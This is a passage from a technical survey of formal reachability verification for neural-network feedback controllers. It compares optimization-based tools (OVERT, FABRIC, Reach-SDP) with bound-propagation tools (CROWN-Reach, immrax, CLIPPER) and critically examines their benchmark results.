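For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], ρ is about 2.06. On [−40, 40], it is about 1.08, so each additional degree reduces the error by only 7 or 8 percent. For wide sets, the required degree grows roughly in proportion to w/d.

By the theorem, the largest half-width on which a Taylor polynomial's error stays below a tolerance ε is approximately d·ε^(1/N) at high degree N. This approaches the cap, d, as N grows. For the sigmoid, where d = π, the formula gives 1.3 at degree 16 with a tolerance of one in a million, and Xie and Alanwar measured 1.42. With their Chebyshev bound, the half-width passes π at about degree 20.

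The claim in the preprint's abstract is stronger, with a cap that holds for every Taylor degree. This is false at low degrees when the tolerance is loose. For example, the sigmoid's degree-zero Taylor polynomial at the origin is the constant ½, which is within ½ of the sigmoid on an interval of any width. The theorem shows only that raising the degree cannot give an accurate Taylor approximation beyond the cap.

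### Sharp gates

The cap matters most for controllers that switch smoothly between two modes. Such a controller can use a gate σ(x/τ), which is close to 0 for negative x and close to 1 for positive x, and blend the outputs of the modes accordingly. The smaller τ is, the sharper the switch. The singularities of the gate are at ±iπτ, so for an expansion at m they are at distance

d = √(m² + π²τ²).

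For τ = 0.1, the cap is about 0.31 at m = 0 and about 2.02 at m = 2. It is lowest at m = 0, where the controller switches, and halving τ halves it there. Ordinary sigmoid neurons with large weights have the same problem, because a narrow range of states can produce a wide range of inputs to the neuron. For tanh, the cap at zero is π/2, half the sigmoid's π.

POLAR is partly protected because it switches to a Bernstein polynomial when that gives a smaller error. On [−4, 4], the Bernstein polynomial is already much more accurate than the Taylor polynomial at degree 4, but its error shrinks slowly and is still 0.019 at degree 32.

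To measure the effect on closed loops, Xie and Alanwar ran the same polynomial-zonotope program with Taylor and with Chebyshev approximations, keeping everything else equal. On published benchmarks with their usual initial sets, including TORA, the two tubes agreed to eight digits because the sets were too small for the choice to matter. When they enlarged the initial box for TORA with a sigmoid controller, the Taylor version could complete the analysis for boxes up to 76 times as wide as the published one, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. With a tanh controller, the limits were 108 and 181 times, respectively.

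On most other systems, Chebyshev polynomials allowed initial sets only 5 to 22 percent wider than Taylor polynomials did. Each step of the program encloses part of the set in a box, and the resulting wrapping effect soon limits both versions. The advantage was larger in earlier experiments, with ratios of 1.33 to 1.38, but it fell to between 1.09 and 1.22 after Xie and Alanwar improved the Taylor version's error bounds. Splitting the initial set can also make up for the difference, though this took 1.4 to 3 times as many runs in their tests. Chebyshev polynomials have no advantage for plants with polynomial equations, which need no approximation, or for ReLU networks, which have no complex singularities to avoid.

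But even a small margin can decide whether verification succeeds. For an oscillator with a damping term 1/(1 + x²), the Taylor tube from one large initial set blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved that the state stays within bounds and reaches the goal.

These certificates apply only to discrete maps. Each map advances the state by a fixed Runge-Kutta step, a numerical integration formula, and the analysis treats the result as exact. A proof for the continuous plant would also need a bound on the integration error in every step and an enclosure of the motion between steps. Xie and Alanwar omit both because they would be the same for the two versions. This keeps the comparison fair, but their proofs cover less than those of Sherlock or POLAR, which enclose the continuous motion.

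## 2020 to 2026: discrete-time loops as optimization problems

In discrete time there is no motion between steps to enclose, so a tool does not need a differential equation solver. It can write the loop as constraints and use an optimization solver to bound each state variable. For K steps, the unknowns are the states x(0), …, x(K), the control values and the outputs of all neurons. The constraints require x(0) to lie in X₀ and each later state to follow from the one before. Maximizing and minimizing each entry of x(K) then gives a box around R(K).

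Every solution of these constraints is a trajectory in which each state has its own control value, so there is no dependency loss. The only overapproximation comes from drawing a box around the final set. The problem is hard to solve because ReLUs and nonlinear plant equations both make it non-convex.

### One binary variable per ReLU

Sherlock already used mixed-integer linear programs to compare a network with a polynomial. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a tighter encoding from a tool called MIPVerify. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y and a binary variable t satisfy

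y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ut, y ≤ z − l(1 − t).

As in Sherlock's encoding, t = 1 selects the active case and t = 0 the inactive one. The pairs (z, y) that satisfy the constraints are exactly the graph of ReLU on [l, u], so the encoding adds no error. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no binary variable.

Sherlock's version replaces both u and −l with one large constant M. It is just as exact, but slower to solve. A solver first lets every t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program and gives a bound on the answer. It then fixes the binary variables one at a time and discards every branch whose bound is worse than a solution it already has. With l = −1 and u = 2, allowing fractional t gives the same triangle that approximate star sets use, where y is at most 2/3 at z = 0. With M = 10, y could be as large as 5 at z = 0, so the bounds are weaker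 and the solver has to search more branches.

For a linear plant, the complete problem is a mixed-integer linear program, and solving it gives the exact minimum and maximum of each state variable. Maximizing in directions that combine several state variables gives a polytope that can come as close as desired to the convex hull of R(K). However, the number of binary variables grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

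### Reach-SDP: quadratic constraints without branching

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, avoid binary variables by describing a ReLU as

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y² = zy.

The equation means that y(y − z) = 0, so y is either 0 or z, and the description is again exact. The approximation comes from how the solver uses it. Instead of trying the two cases, it adds up multiples of the constraints to derive new inequalities. For example, if z lies in [−a, a], then

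(y − z/2)² = y² − zy + z²/4 = z²/4 ≤ a²/4,

and therefore y ≤ z/2 + a/2. This is the upper edge of the triangle, derived without splitting into cases.

In the toy loop, the next state is x − 0.5p + 0.5q, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). For x in [−a, a], the bounds p ≥ x and q ≤ (a − x)/2 imply that the next state is at most 0.25x + 0.25a, which is at most 0.5a. By symmetry, it is at least −0.5a. The tube's width therefore halves at every step, as the true set's does, whereas the polynomial enclosures in the previous section only reduced the width to 0.75 or 0.625 of its previous value.

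Reach-SDP automates this kind of derivation. It fixes a direction c and searches for the smallest b for which some weighted sum of the constraints implies c·x(k+1) ≤ b. The sum implies this bound if a certain symmetric matrix, which depends on b and the weights, has no positive eigenvalue. Minimizing b under this condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. Further constraints link pairs of neurons and hold because the slope of ReLU between any two inputs lies between 0 and 1.

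The method gives up exactness to achieve this running time. Some true inequalities have no proof of this form, so the computed set can be too large, and the method does not use branching to tighten it. Each step starts from the set computed in the previous one, so wrapping can enlarge the set further. The plant must be linear.

Hu and colleagues tested their semidefinite program on two small systems. The first has two state variables and a controller with 15 hidden neurons. Using octagons, they proved that it gets close to the origin in six steps without breaking a speed limit. The second is a quadrotor with six state variables and a controller with 64 hidden neurons. Its model becomes linear when the tangents of the pitch and roll angles serve as control inputs. Ellipsoids were enough to prove that it reaches a target region after ten steps of 0.1 seconds. The program's matrix has a row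 for each state variable and each neuron, plus a few more, which makes 77 rows for the quadrotor. Larger networks soon require a lot of computation, so *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaced the semidefinite program with a linear one.

### OVERT: bounding the plant by straight lines

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, extended the mixed-integer approach to nonlinear plants. OVERT encloses each nonlinear term between two piecewise-linear functions, which the solver can treat much like ReLUs. It first breaks the plant equation into parts that each contain one nonlinear function of one variable. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

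v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃.

For products, it shifts both factors so that they are positive and uses xy = exp(log x + log y).

Next, it computes the bounds. Where a function is convex, a line between two points of its graph lies above the graph and a tangent lies below it. Where it is concave, the roles are reversed. OVERT places the points so that the area between the bound and the function is as small as possible. For the upper bound of a convex function f, this requires

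f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

at every interior point xᵢ. For x², the condition spaces the points evenly, and doubling the number of pieces cuts the largest gap to a quarter. A numerical error in placing the points makes this bound looser but not wrong, since any line between two points of the graph is valid. OVERT also moves all bounds outwards by a small margin to allow for rounding.

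More pieces mean more binary variables, but Sidrane and colleagues found that these extra variables had little effect because the solver was much more sensitive to the binary variables from the network. They used enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2 percent.

### Concrete and symbolic reachability

OVERT can use its constraints in two ways. The first, concrete reachability, computes a box around the next states at each step, discards the constraints and starts again from the box. This is fast because each problem contains only one copy of the network, but boxing the set at every step causes wrapping and dependency loss.

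Symbolic reachability keeps all the constraints from an earlier step onward and computes a box only at the end. This box is much tighter, but the optimization problem contains a copy of the network and the plant for every step. A five-step problem for a controller with 300 neurons can have 1,500 binary variables from the network alone.

When the square from the section on differential equations rotates 45 degrees per step, concrete reachability gives a half-width of about 5.7 after five steps. A symbolic query over the same five steps gives √2, the smallest half-width possible for an upright box that contains the rotated square.

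OVERT alternates between concrete steps and symbolic queries. For example, it might take nine concrete steps and then run a symbolic query from step 0 to step 10. The tight box from this query becomes the starting point for the next round. The concrete steps are still necessary because the piecewise-linear bounds hold only on a limited range of states, which the boxes define. Overapproximation in the concrete steps therefore still has some effect on the symbolic queries. If a box is too wide, OVERT has to bound the sine over a longer interval than necessary, and the bound is looser for the same number of pieces.

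For a pendulum controlled by a network with 100 hidden neurons, concrete reachability took less than 4 minutes for 25 steps but could not prove that the angle stays above a limit. Adding symbolic queries at steps 10, 20 and 25 proved this bound but raised the time to just under 12 minutes.

To compute reachable sets, OVERT uses the bound that the solver has proved for each optimum, not the best solution it has found. The proved bound may make a set slightly too large, but the best solution found could make it too small and the tube unsound.

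OVERT can also check safety without computing reachable sets, by adding "x(k) is unsafe" to the constraints and checking whether any solution exists. If none does, the system is safe at step k. A solution may be spurious, because the bounds on the plant allow some motions that the real plant does not. Simulating the plant from the solution's starting state can show whether the violation is real.

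### OVERT's results

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV and with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear constraints, on a pendulum and on TORA, the cart with a rotating weight. Each tool had up to 12 hours.

| Problem | dReal | NNV | OVERT, reachable sets | OVERT, safety check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 50 neurons, 25 steps | no answer | not proved, 483 s | proved, 99 s | proved, 77 s |
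| TORA, 75 neurons, 15 steps | proved, 12,655 s | no answer | proved, 232 s | proved, 79 s |

The comparison may be unfair to NNV, since Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for these discrete-time plants themselves. On the pendulum, NNV's sets grew to a size of around a million, and from step 21 they no longer contained the true states. Sidrane and colleagues suspect numerical errors, which can make a sound algorithm produce an unsound tube when the numbers become extreme.

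Larger networks also slowed OVERT. Computing reachable sets for TORA with a controller of three layers of 100 neurons took more than 18 hours, although the safety check alone took less than 9 minutes. The number of state variables mattered less. Analyzing a cruise-control system with six state variables, 55 steps and about 60 neurons took only 1.24 times as long as analyzing the two-variable pendulum with 100 neurons.

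OVERT also proved that a car does not reach its goal within ten steps. This was an easy case, because the car starts about 10 units from the goal and, at its initial speed, would cover only about 3 units in the 2 seconds that ten steps last.

All of these plants are discretized differential equations, so Sidrane and colleagues did not compare OVERT with Sherlock or Verisig, which analyse continuous-time systems.

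### Polyhedral enclosures

OVERT handles products inefficiently because bounding xy requires separate bounds for two logarithms and an exponential, which the solver must connect through extra variables. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues replaced this approach in OvertPoly, a successor that bounds functions of several variables directly.

OvertPoly places a grid over the variables and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It then divides the grid cells into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and interpolates linearly on each. The resulting lower and upper surfaces form a polyhedral enclosure, which must contain the function. For example, the product xy on the unit square is 0 at three corners and 1 at the fourth. Linear interpolation lies up to ¼ above or up to ¼ below xy, depending on which diagonal divides the square. Subtracting ¼ from the corner values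 for the lower surface and adding ¼ for the upper one therefore encloses xy with either diagonal. Halving the width of the cells reduces this margin to 1/16.

OvertPoly builds enclosures of complicated functions from enclosures of simple ones. To add two functions, it extends both grids to the same set of variables, inserts the missing grid points by interpolation, and adds the stored values. Akinwande and colleagues prove that all three operations preserve the enclosure. Like OVERT, OvertPoly then turns the result into a mixed-integer linear program, and it again combines concrete and symbolic steps.

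They report that OvertPoly performs better than both OVERT and CORA on a set of benchmarks. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) ran OvertPoly's forward analysis on the same TORA plant, from the same initial box and with a network that again had three layers of 100 neurons. It took 2.2 seconds for 20 steps, while OVERT had needed more than 18 hours for 15. The ratio is almost 30,000, but the method may not account for all of the difference. The two networks were trained separately, the computers were different, and OVERT's own safety check shows how much the running time on this problem depends on the query given to the solver.

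### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

The methods described so far all work forwards from the initial set. FABRIC also works backwards from the unsafe set or the goal. It divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps, then compares the forward and backward sets at step F.

With disturbances, the backward set depends on the specification. For an avoid specification, FABRIC needs all states from which some disturbance could lead to an unsafe state within B steps. An overapproximation of this set is sound. If the forward sets up to step F avoid the unsafe set, and the last one also avoids the backward set, the system is safe over the full horizon. For a reach specification, FABRIC needs states from which every disturbance leads to the goal in B steps. This set must be underapproximated, because including a state that doesn't belong could invalidate the proof. If the underapproximation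 contains the whole forward set at step F, all trajectories reach the goal.

To overapproximate a backward set, FABRIC maximizes and minimizes each state variable under the constraint that the next state lies in the target. The predecessors are unknown at first, so the bounds on the plant have to cover the whole operating domain and are very loose. FABRIC then computes new bounds over the resulting smaller box and repeats the optimization. For an aircraft-attitude model with six state variables, this refinement reduced the volume of the box by a factor of about 200.

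The underapproximation takes more work. The most successful of three variants draws sample states from the outer box and keeps those that provably reach the target. It then fits a large box inside their convex hull and runs a forward analysis from this box. FABRIC accepts the box only if the analysis shows that every state in it reaches the target, so the samples affect the box's size but not whether the proof is valid.

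Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward analysis alone. These are the times in seconds for their medium-sized controllers:

| System | Steps | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 20 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| Car | 50 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Aircraft attitude | 10 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |

FABRIC was more than four times as fast on the car, and over seven times as fast with the largest controller. It was slower on TORA because the forward analysis was already quick. On the attitude model, it was faster for the avoid specification and slower for the reach specification.

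These ratios somewhat overstate FABRIC's advantage, since a single forward run can check both specifications. With its two times added together, FABRIC is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast as forward analysis on the car but takes about twice as long on the attitude model. A version of FABRIC that reused the forward sets for both checks should take less time than these sums.

The saving is surprisingly large, given that only three of the car's 50 steps were backward steps. A likely reason is that those three steps shortened the last symbolic query from ten steps to seven, and the difficulty of such a query can grow very quickly with its length.

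The backward sets include only states in the operating domain, so the avoid proof also depends on the trajectories staying inside it during the last steps. In the published definition of the car, the domain limits the speed to between −1 and 1, although the car starts at 1.5. If this is not a misprint, the proof holds only if the car has slowed to within that range by step 47.

### Network size and activation functions

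The mixed-integer encoding is exact only for piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. OVERT can enclose tanh or the sigmoid between piecewise-linear bounds, as it does for the plant, but each neuron then needs several pieces. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on a single layer of 25 tanh neurons and obtained tight sets, but they did not expect it to scale as well as the ReLU encoding.

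For ReLU controllers, the main limit is the number of neurons that can switch between active and inactive. The largest networks in the FABRIC experiments had 1,000 neurons in one layer or 200 in each of three layers. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues conclude that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks. Their newer tool, CLIPPER, keeps the polyhedral enclosures but replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bounds and splitting.

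## 2021 to 2026: linear bounds and splitting

Exact methods also failed on large networks outside control loops, such as image classifiers. Many researchers who verify such networks switched to linear bound propagation, which bounds the network's output from below and above by linear functions of the input. This takes about as much work as computing a gradient and needs no binary variables. The bounds can be loose, so a verifier splits the problem into smaller parts until the bounds are tight enough or a time limit expires. Since 2021, several tools have applied bound propagation with splitting to networks in control loops.

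### Two lines around a ReLU

Suppose that a ReLU's input x ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive. ReLU is convex, so the straight line between the two ends of its graph lies above it:

ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies below it:

ReLU(x) ≥ αx.

For any α between 0 and 1, αx is a lower bound on ReLU(x), because αx ≤ x when x is positive and αx ≤ 0 when x is negative. If the input cannot change sign, ReLU is linear on the whole interval and needs no approximation.

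Approximate star sets use the same upper line but keep both extreme lower lines, 0 and x. Keeping only one lower line loses some precision but removes the need for linear programs. A common rule is to choose the slope α that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines, which gives α = 1 if u is larger than −l and α = 0 if u is smaller. The network verifier α,β-CROWN can instead adjust the slope for every neuron by gradient descent. Every slope from 0 to 1 is valid, so the bounds are still correct if the descent stops early, though they are looser.

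The same approach works for the operations in a plant's equations. For sines and sigmoids, α,β-CROWN uses chords and tangents, as OVERT does, but only one line on each side. For a product xy with x ≥ l₁ and y ≥ l₂, multiplying out (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 gives the linear lower bound

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂.

### From the output back to the input

A network has many neurons, and the verifier has to combine their lines into one bound. Li and colleagues describe how the algorithm CROWN does this, starting from the output. For an upper bound it works as follows:

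1. Write the quantity of interest as a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs.
2. Replace each neuron's output by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Write each neuron's input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Find the largest value of the resulting linear function on the input box, by setting each input to whichever end of its interval gives the larger value.

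Step 2 requires the range [l, u] of each neuron's input. CROWN can find these ranges by treating each neuron in turn as the output, starting with the first layer.

In the toy loop, the network computes u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−a, a], and the next state is x + 0.5u. For an upper bound on u, the first neuron has a negative weight and gets the lower line αx, while the second gets the upper line (a − x)/2. Therefore

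u ≤ −αx + (a − x)/2,
x + 0.5u ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25a.

The best slope depends on which of these two quantities matters:

| Slope α | Upper bound on u | Upper bound on the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a |
| 0.5 | 1.5a | 0.75a |
| 1 | 2a | 0.5a |

The true maximum of u is a, so a verifier that analyzes only the network would use α = 0. With that slope, the computed tube never shrinks. The slope α = 1 gives the worst bound on u but the exact bound on the next state, because the calculation combines the x terms before replacing x with an interval. The lower bounds behave symmetrically. A tool can therefore gain precision by optimizing the slopes for the next state instead of the control value.

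Backward substitution runs well on graphics processors because it is mostly matrix multiplications, done in the same order for every input box. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Mixed-integer solvers benefit much less from graphics processors.

### Linear bounds and a linear plant

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, joined CROWN's bounds to discrete-time linear plants, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k). To bound the next state in a direction c, their method looks at the sign of each entry of cB. For an upper bound, it replaces the corresponding control input by its upper line if the sign is positive and by its lower line if it is negative. The result is a linear function m·x + n of the current state. On a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε₁, ε₂ and so on, its maximum is

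m·x̂ + |m₁|ε₁ + |m₂|ε₂ + … + n.

Each step therefore needs only this formula and no optimization solver. Bounded disturbances and sensor noise enter at their worst-case values.

The method represents actuator limits by adding ReLUs to the end of the network. For example, u_max − ReLU(u_max − u) equals u when u is below the limit and u_max when it is above. These ReLUs also need linear bounds, and only a lower bound with slope 0 guarantees that the bounded control value respects the limit.

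Everett and colleagues tested the method on a two-variable system from the Reach-SDP experiments:

| Method | Initial set split? | Time (seconds) | Overapproximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, network and plant analysed separately | no | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Reach-SDP | no | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | yes | 670.26 | 12 |
| Linear bounds joined to the plant | no | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Linear bounds joined to the plant | yes | 0.263 | 34 |

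The first and fourth rows use the same kind of network bounds, but keeping the relation between state and control reduces the error by a factor of about 400. Without splitting, the new method is looser than Reach-SDP. With the initial set divided into 16 parts, the new method is about six times as tight as unsplit Reach-SDP and still 160 times as fast. Everett and colleagues describe the unsplit version as 4,000 times as fast as Reach-SDP, but the times in their table give a factor of about 2,500.

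This formula is not enough for nonlinear plants. Everett and colleagues handled polynomial plants with a semidefinite program, which loses much of the speed. CROWN-Reach, immrax and CLIPPER each use a different method to combine the network's bounds with a nonlinear plant's dynamics.

### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds inside Taylor models

CROWN-Reach comes from the group behind α,β-CROWN. Its code is public, but according to Sasaki and colleagues, the paper detailing the algorithm was still in preparation in 2026. In their outline, CROWN or α-CROWN bounds the network, Flow* encloses the plant's motion with Taylor models, and the tool combines the two symbolically so that the control value remains a function of the state. The tool also splits the state set and searches for violations by sampling.

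A Taylor model has only one polynomial, so a pair of lines has to become a single line plus an error interval. One way is to use the line halfway between them, with half of their largest gap as the error. In the toy loop with α = 1 for both neurons, the lines are parallel and

u ∈ −1.5x + [−0.5a, 0.5a].

The next state then lies in 0.25x + [−0.25a, 0.25a], which has the exact half-width of 0.5a. POLAR's quadratic polynomials reduced the tube to 0.625 of its width per step, so a well-chosen line gives a tighter bound here. But a line is a poor approximation when the controller's output curves strongly over the state set, and the error interval must cover the difference.

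CROWN-Reach handles large networks more easily than tools that pass polynomials through every neuron. It can compute the linear bounds on a GPU, but Flow* runs on CPUs, so the Taylor models are likely to take most of the computing time for plants with many state variables.

### immrax: one trajectory for a whole box

The tool *immrax* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) encloses the reachable set in a box and uses a differential equation to describe how the box moves. In n dimensions, the box has n lower ends and n upper ends, and these 2n numbers are the state of what the paper calls an embedding system. Each variable's upper end moves at the variable's highest rate of change on the face where the variable equals that end, and its lower end moves at the lowest rate on the opposite face. Only the faces matter, because a trajectory would have to cross one of them to leave the box.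 A single trajectory of the embedding system therefore bounds every trajectory of the original system. The underlying theory is called mixed monotone reachability.

For x′ = −x on [−b, b], the upper end moves at the rate −b and the lower end at the rate b, so the box shrinks exactly as fast as the true set. Moore's boxes could not shrink at all. The result is much worse for the rotating plant x′ = y, y′ = −x. On the right-hand face of a square with half-width b, y can be as high as b, so the face moves outwards at the rate b, and the other three do the same. The half-width then grows as e^t, by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, in each revolution. Upright boxes showed the same growth as the step size approached zero.

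To bound the rates, immrax can evaluate the plant's equations in interval arithmetic or use intervals for their partial derivatives. The derivatives bound the plant by a linear expression in state and control with interval coefficients. immrax can substitute CROWN's linear bounds on the control into this expression, and the controller's stabilizing terms can then cancel the plant's destabilizing ones. However, the derivatives sometimes give looser bounds than interval arithmetic. For (x₁ + x₂)² with both variables in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives the exact range [0, 0.04], while two versions based on derivatives give [−0.08, 0.08] and [−0.06, 0.06].

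The whole calculation runs on graphics processors, so immrax can follow many small boxes at once. It is also differentiable, so it can be used during training. However, the theorem covers the exact solution of the embedding system, and Harapanahalli and colleagues note that their program does not bound rounding errors. A continuous-time proof would also need a bound on the integration error. In the 2026 competition, immrax assumed continuous feedback instead of sample-and-hold, so its results there apply to a different model of the controller. Sasaki and colleagues mention that immrax now has a second algorithm for polytopes, which linearizes the system around a central trajectory and can use sets that fit better than axis-aligned boxes.

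### CLIPPER: network and plant in one graph

CLIPPER (Akinwande et al., 2026) treats the plant as part of the network. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept any computation graph, meaning a function written as a chain of simple operations. CLIPPER builds a graph with one copy of the controller and the plant for each time step, then substitutes backwards from the final state to the initial state.

This requires linear bounds on the plant's equations. CLIPPER starts from OvertPoly's polyhedral enclosures. For the lower bound, it picks any slope and shifts the plane down until it lies on or below the enclosure's lower value at every grid point. The plane then also lies below the surface interpolated from those values, and therefore below the function. The upper bound works the same way, and gradient descent can improve both slopes.

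For example, a grid with points −1, 0 and 1 bounds x² from below with the values 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, and from above with the values 1, 0 and 1. With slope 0, the linear bounds are −0.25 ≤ x² ≤ 1, a gap of 1.25. On the right half, from 0 to 1, slope 1 gives x − 0.25 ≤ x² ≤ x, a gap of 0.25.

These bounds trade some tightness for speed. In a test on the Unicycle benchmark, a simple model of a car, Akinwande and colleagues also tried breaking the plant's equations into elementary operations and bounding each one separately. The resulting set at step 15 had less than a third of the volume but took seven times as long to compute.

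*DRIP* (2022) had already put plant and controller into one graph, so that it could bound the whole closed-loop step for reachability backwards in time. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) distinguishes two ways to cover T steps. A tool can bound one step T times, as that paper does, or bound a single graph containing T copies of the loop. The two methods make different trade-offs between computation and tightness.

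CLIPPER first makes a quick step-by-step pass, mainly to find the ranges on which its linear bounds must hold. If that pass proves the specification, CLIPPER stops. Otherwise it substitutes backwards through several steps at once, much like OVERT's symbolic queries but without a mixed-integer solver.

### Where to split

Linear bounds are tighter on smaller sets, so all three tools can divide the initial set, bound each part and take the union of the results. In the toy loop, one cut at zero makes the calculation exact for any choice of slopes. On [0, a], the first neuron is always active and the second always inactive, so the bounds reduce to u = −x. On [−a, 0], the second is active and the first inactive, and u is again −x. The next state, 0.5x, has the same sign as x, so each part stays on its side of zero and never needs another cut.

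With several state variables, it is less obvious where to split. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The simpler one halves the longest side of the box. The other multiplies the length of each side by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halves the side with the largest product, because that variable contributes most to the spread of the bound. Everett and colleagues draw a box around the simulated states at each step and keep splitting the parts of the initial set whose computed tubes extend beyond these boxes. The simulations affect only which parts the program splits, so the result remains sound.

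A verifier can also split on the sign of a neuron's input, as Reluplex does. Backward substitution does not automatically use the fact that only some of the states belong to each case. In the toy loop, suppose that the first neuron is active, so x ≥ 0. The next state is then at least 0.5x, but the minimum of 0.5x over the full interval [−a, a] is −0.5a. Since x ≥ 0, subtracting a positive multiple of x can only lower the bound, so it remains valid:

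next state ≥ 0.5x − βx, for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0, the exact minimum. β-CROWN adds such a term for every split neuron and optimizes the β values together with the slopes.

CLIPPER can also cut the set of states at an intermediate step, for example into trajectories whose speed at step 15 is at most 2 and those whose speed is at least 2. Every trajectory belongs to at least one part, so proving both parts safe proves the whole set safe. The cut directly narrows the range on which the linear bounds of later steps have to hold. Cutting the initial set narrows that range only indirectly, and less effectively if much of the width at step 15 comes from earlier approximation errors. For each part, CLIPPER restarts the quick pass from step 15 and then substitutes backwards over the remaining horizon. If a cut does not fall on a grid line of the plant's enclosure, CLIPPER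 extends the plant's bounds to the nearest grid line, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

### How the number of parts grows

Cutting each side of a box into k equal intervals gives kⁿ parts for n state variables. Everett and colleagues needed about 0.0164 seconds for each of their 16 parts. If every part took the same time in higher dimensions, which is optimistic, dividing each side into four would have the following cost on the same computer:

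| State variables | Parts with each side halved | Parts with each side quartered | Time for the quartered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.26 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.2 seconds |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 67 seconds |
| 12 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 3.2 days |

A graphics processor that handles 10,000 parts at once would need about 1,700 batches for the last case, but each further halving of every side multiplies the number of parts by 4,096. Everett and colleagues also analysed a system with 270 state variables. Halving every side of its initial set would produce about 10⁸¹ parts.

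In practice, tools split only where it helps, and many initial sets have fewer dimensions than the state. The quadrotor benchmark has 12 state variables, but six of them start at exactly zero. Disturbances add dimensions, because the disturbance at each step is a separate input to the graph. The Unicycle has four state variables and one disturbance over 50 steps, so its graph has 54 inputs that CLIPPER could split.

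The computation needed to split neurons depends on how many of them can change sign, not on the number of state variables. In the Unicycle's 500-neuron controller, Akinwande and colleagues found only seven neurons that could change sign during the quick pass.

### CLIPPER on the competition benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 discrete-time instances derived from the 2025 ARCH-COMP benchmarks. For four of them, simulations indicated that the specification does not hold. There is nothing to prove in those cases, so they counted an instance as solved if the tool computed its reachable sets. Counting the two kinds separately gives:

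| Tool | Proved, of 8 with no known violation | Sets computed, of 4 that do not hold | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| OVERT | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 | 4 |

CLIPPER therefore completed only one more proof than CORA. OvertPoly and OVERT could not run eight of the instances, seven of them because the controllers use sigmoid or tanh functions.

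These results are for forward Euler versions of the plants, and the discretization changes the behavior of some plants considerably. In TORA, a cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂ oscillates on a spring and is driven by a rotating weight. Without the weight's small force, the real cart would keep x₁² + x₂² constant, but an Euler step of length δ would multiply it by 1 + δ². Two of the TORA instances use half-second steps, so the distance from the origin roughly triples in ten steps. Because the weight's force is too small to prevent this, no controller could reach the goal, and the discretization makes both specifications fail.

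The remaining TORA instance has a more serious problem. Its published step is one second, and all state variables must stay between −2 and 2. The equations give

x₁(3) = 2x₂(1) + 0.1 sin x₃(1),

and x₂(1) is at most −1.22 for every state in the published initial set. After three steps, x₁ is therefore below −2.3, whatever the controller does. Yet five of the six tools, including CLIPPER and CORA, supposedly certified this instance. The experiments may have used a shorter step than the published one. If they did not, the certificates are wrong. Leaving this instance out, CLIPPER has five proofs and CORA four.

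No tool solved Quadrotor or 2D Spacecraft Docking. CLIPPER was faster than CORA on most instances that both solved. On the cruise-control benchmark, for example, it took 0.5 seconds and CORA took 60.4. CORA was faster on the Unicycle (13.3 seconds against 79.1) and on both Navigation instances, and computed the smallest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's use of upright boxes. In these systems the direction of motion turns with the vehicle's heading, which rotates the reachable set. The wrapping effect is then larger for upright boxes than for CORA's zonotopes, and CLIPPER spends more time splitting to compensate.

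The comparison also depends on how the rival tools were set up. CORA and immrax have built-in modes for discrete time, but CROWN-Reach does not, so Akinwande and colleagues changed its source code. They replaced Flow*'s continuous integration with the Euler formula and switched off the search for violations. CROWN-Reach's four solved instances are therefore weak evidence about the original tool, which was designed for continuous plants. On the cruise-control benchmark, CORA ran with a lower zonotope order than its developers recommend, because the recommended setting made it crash.

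### What intermediate splits add

To measure the benefit of splitting intermediate states, Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER with and without this option until it had produced 96 parts:

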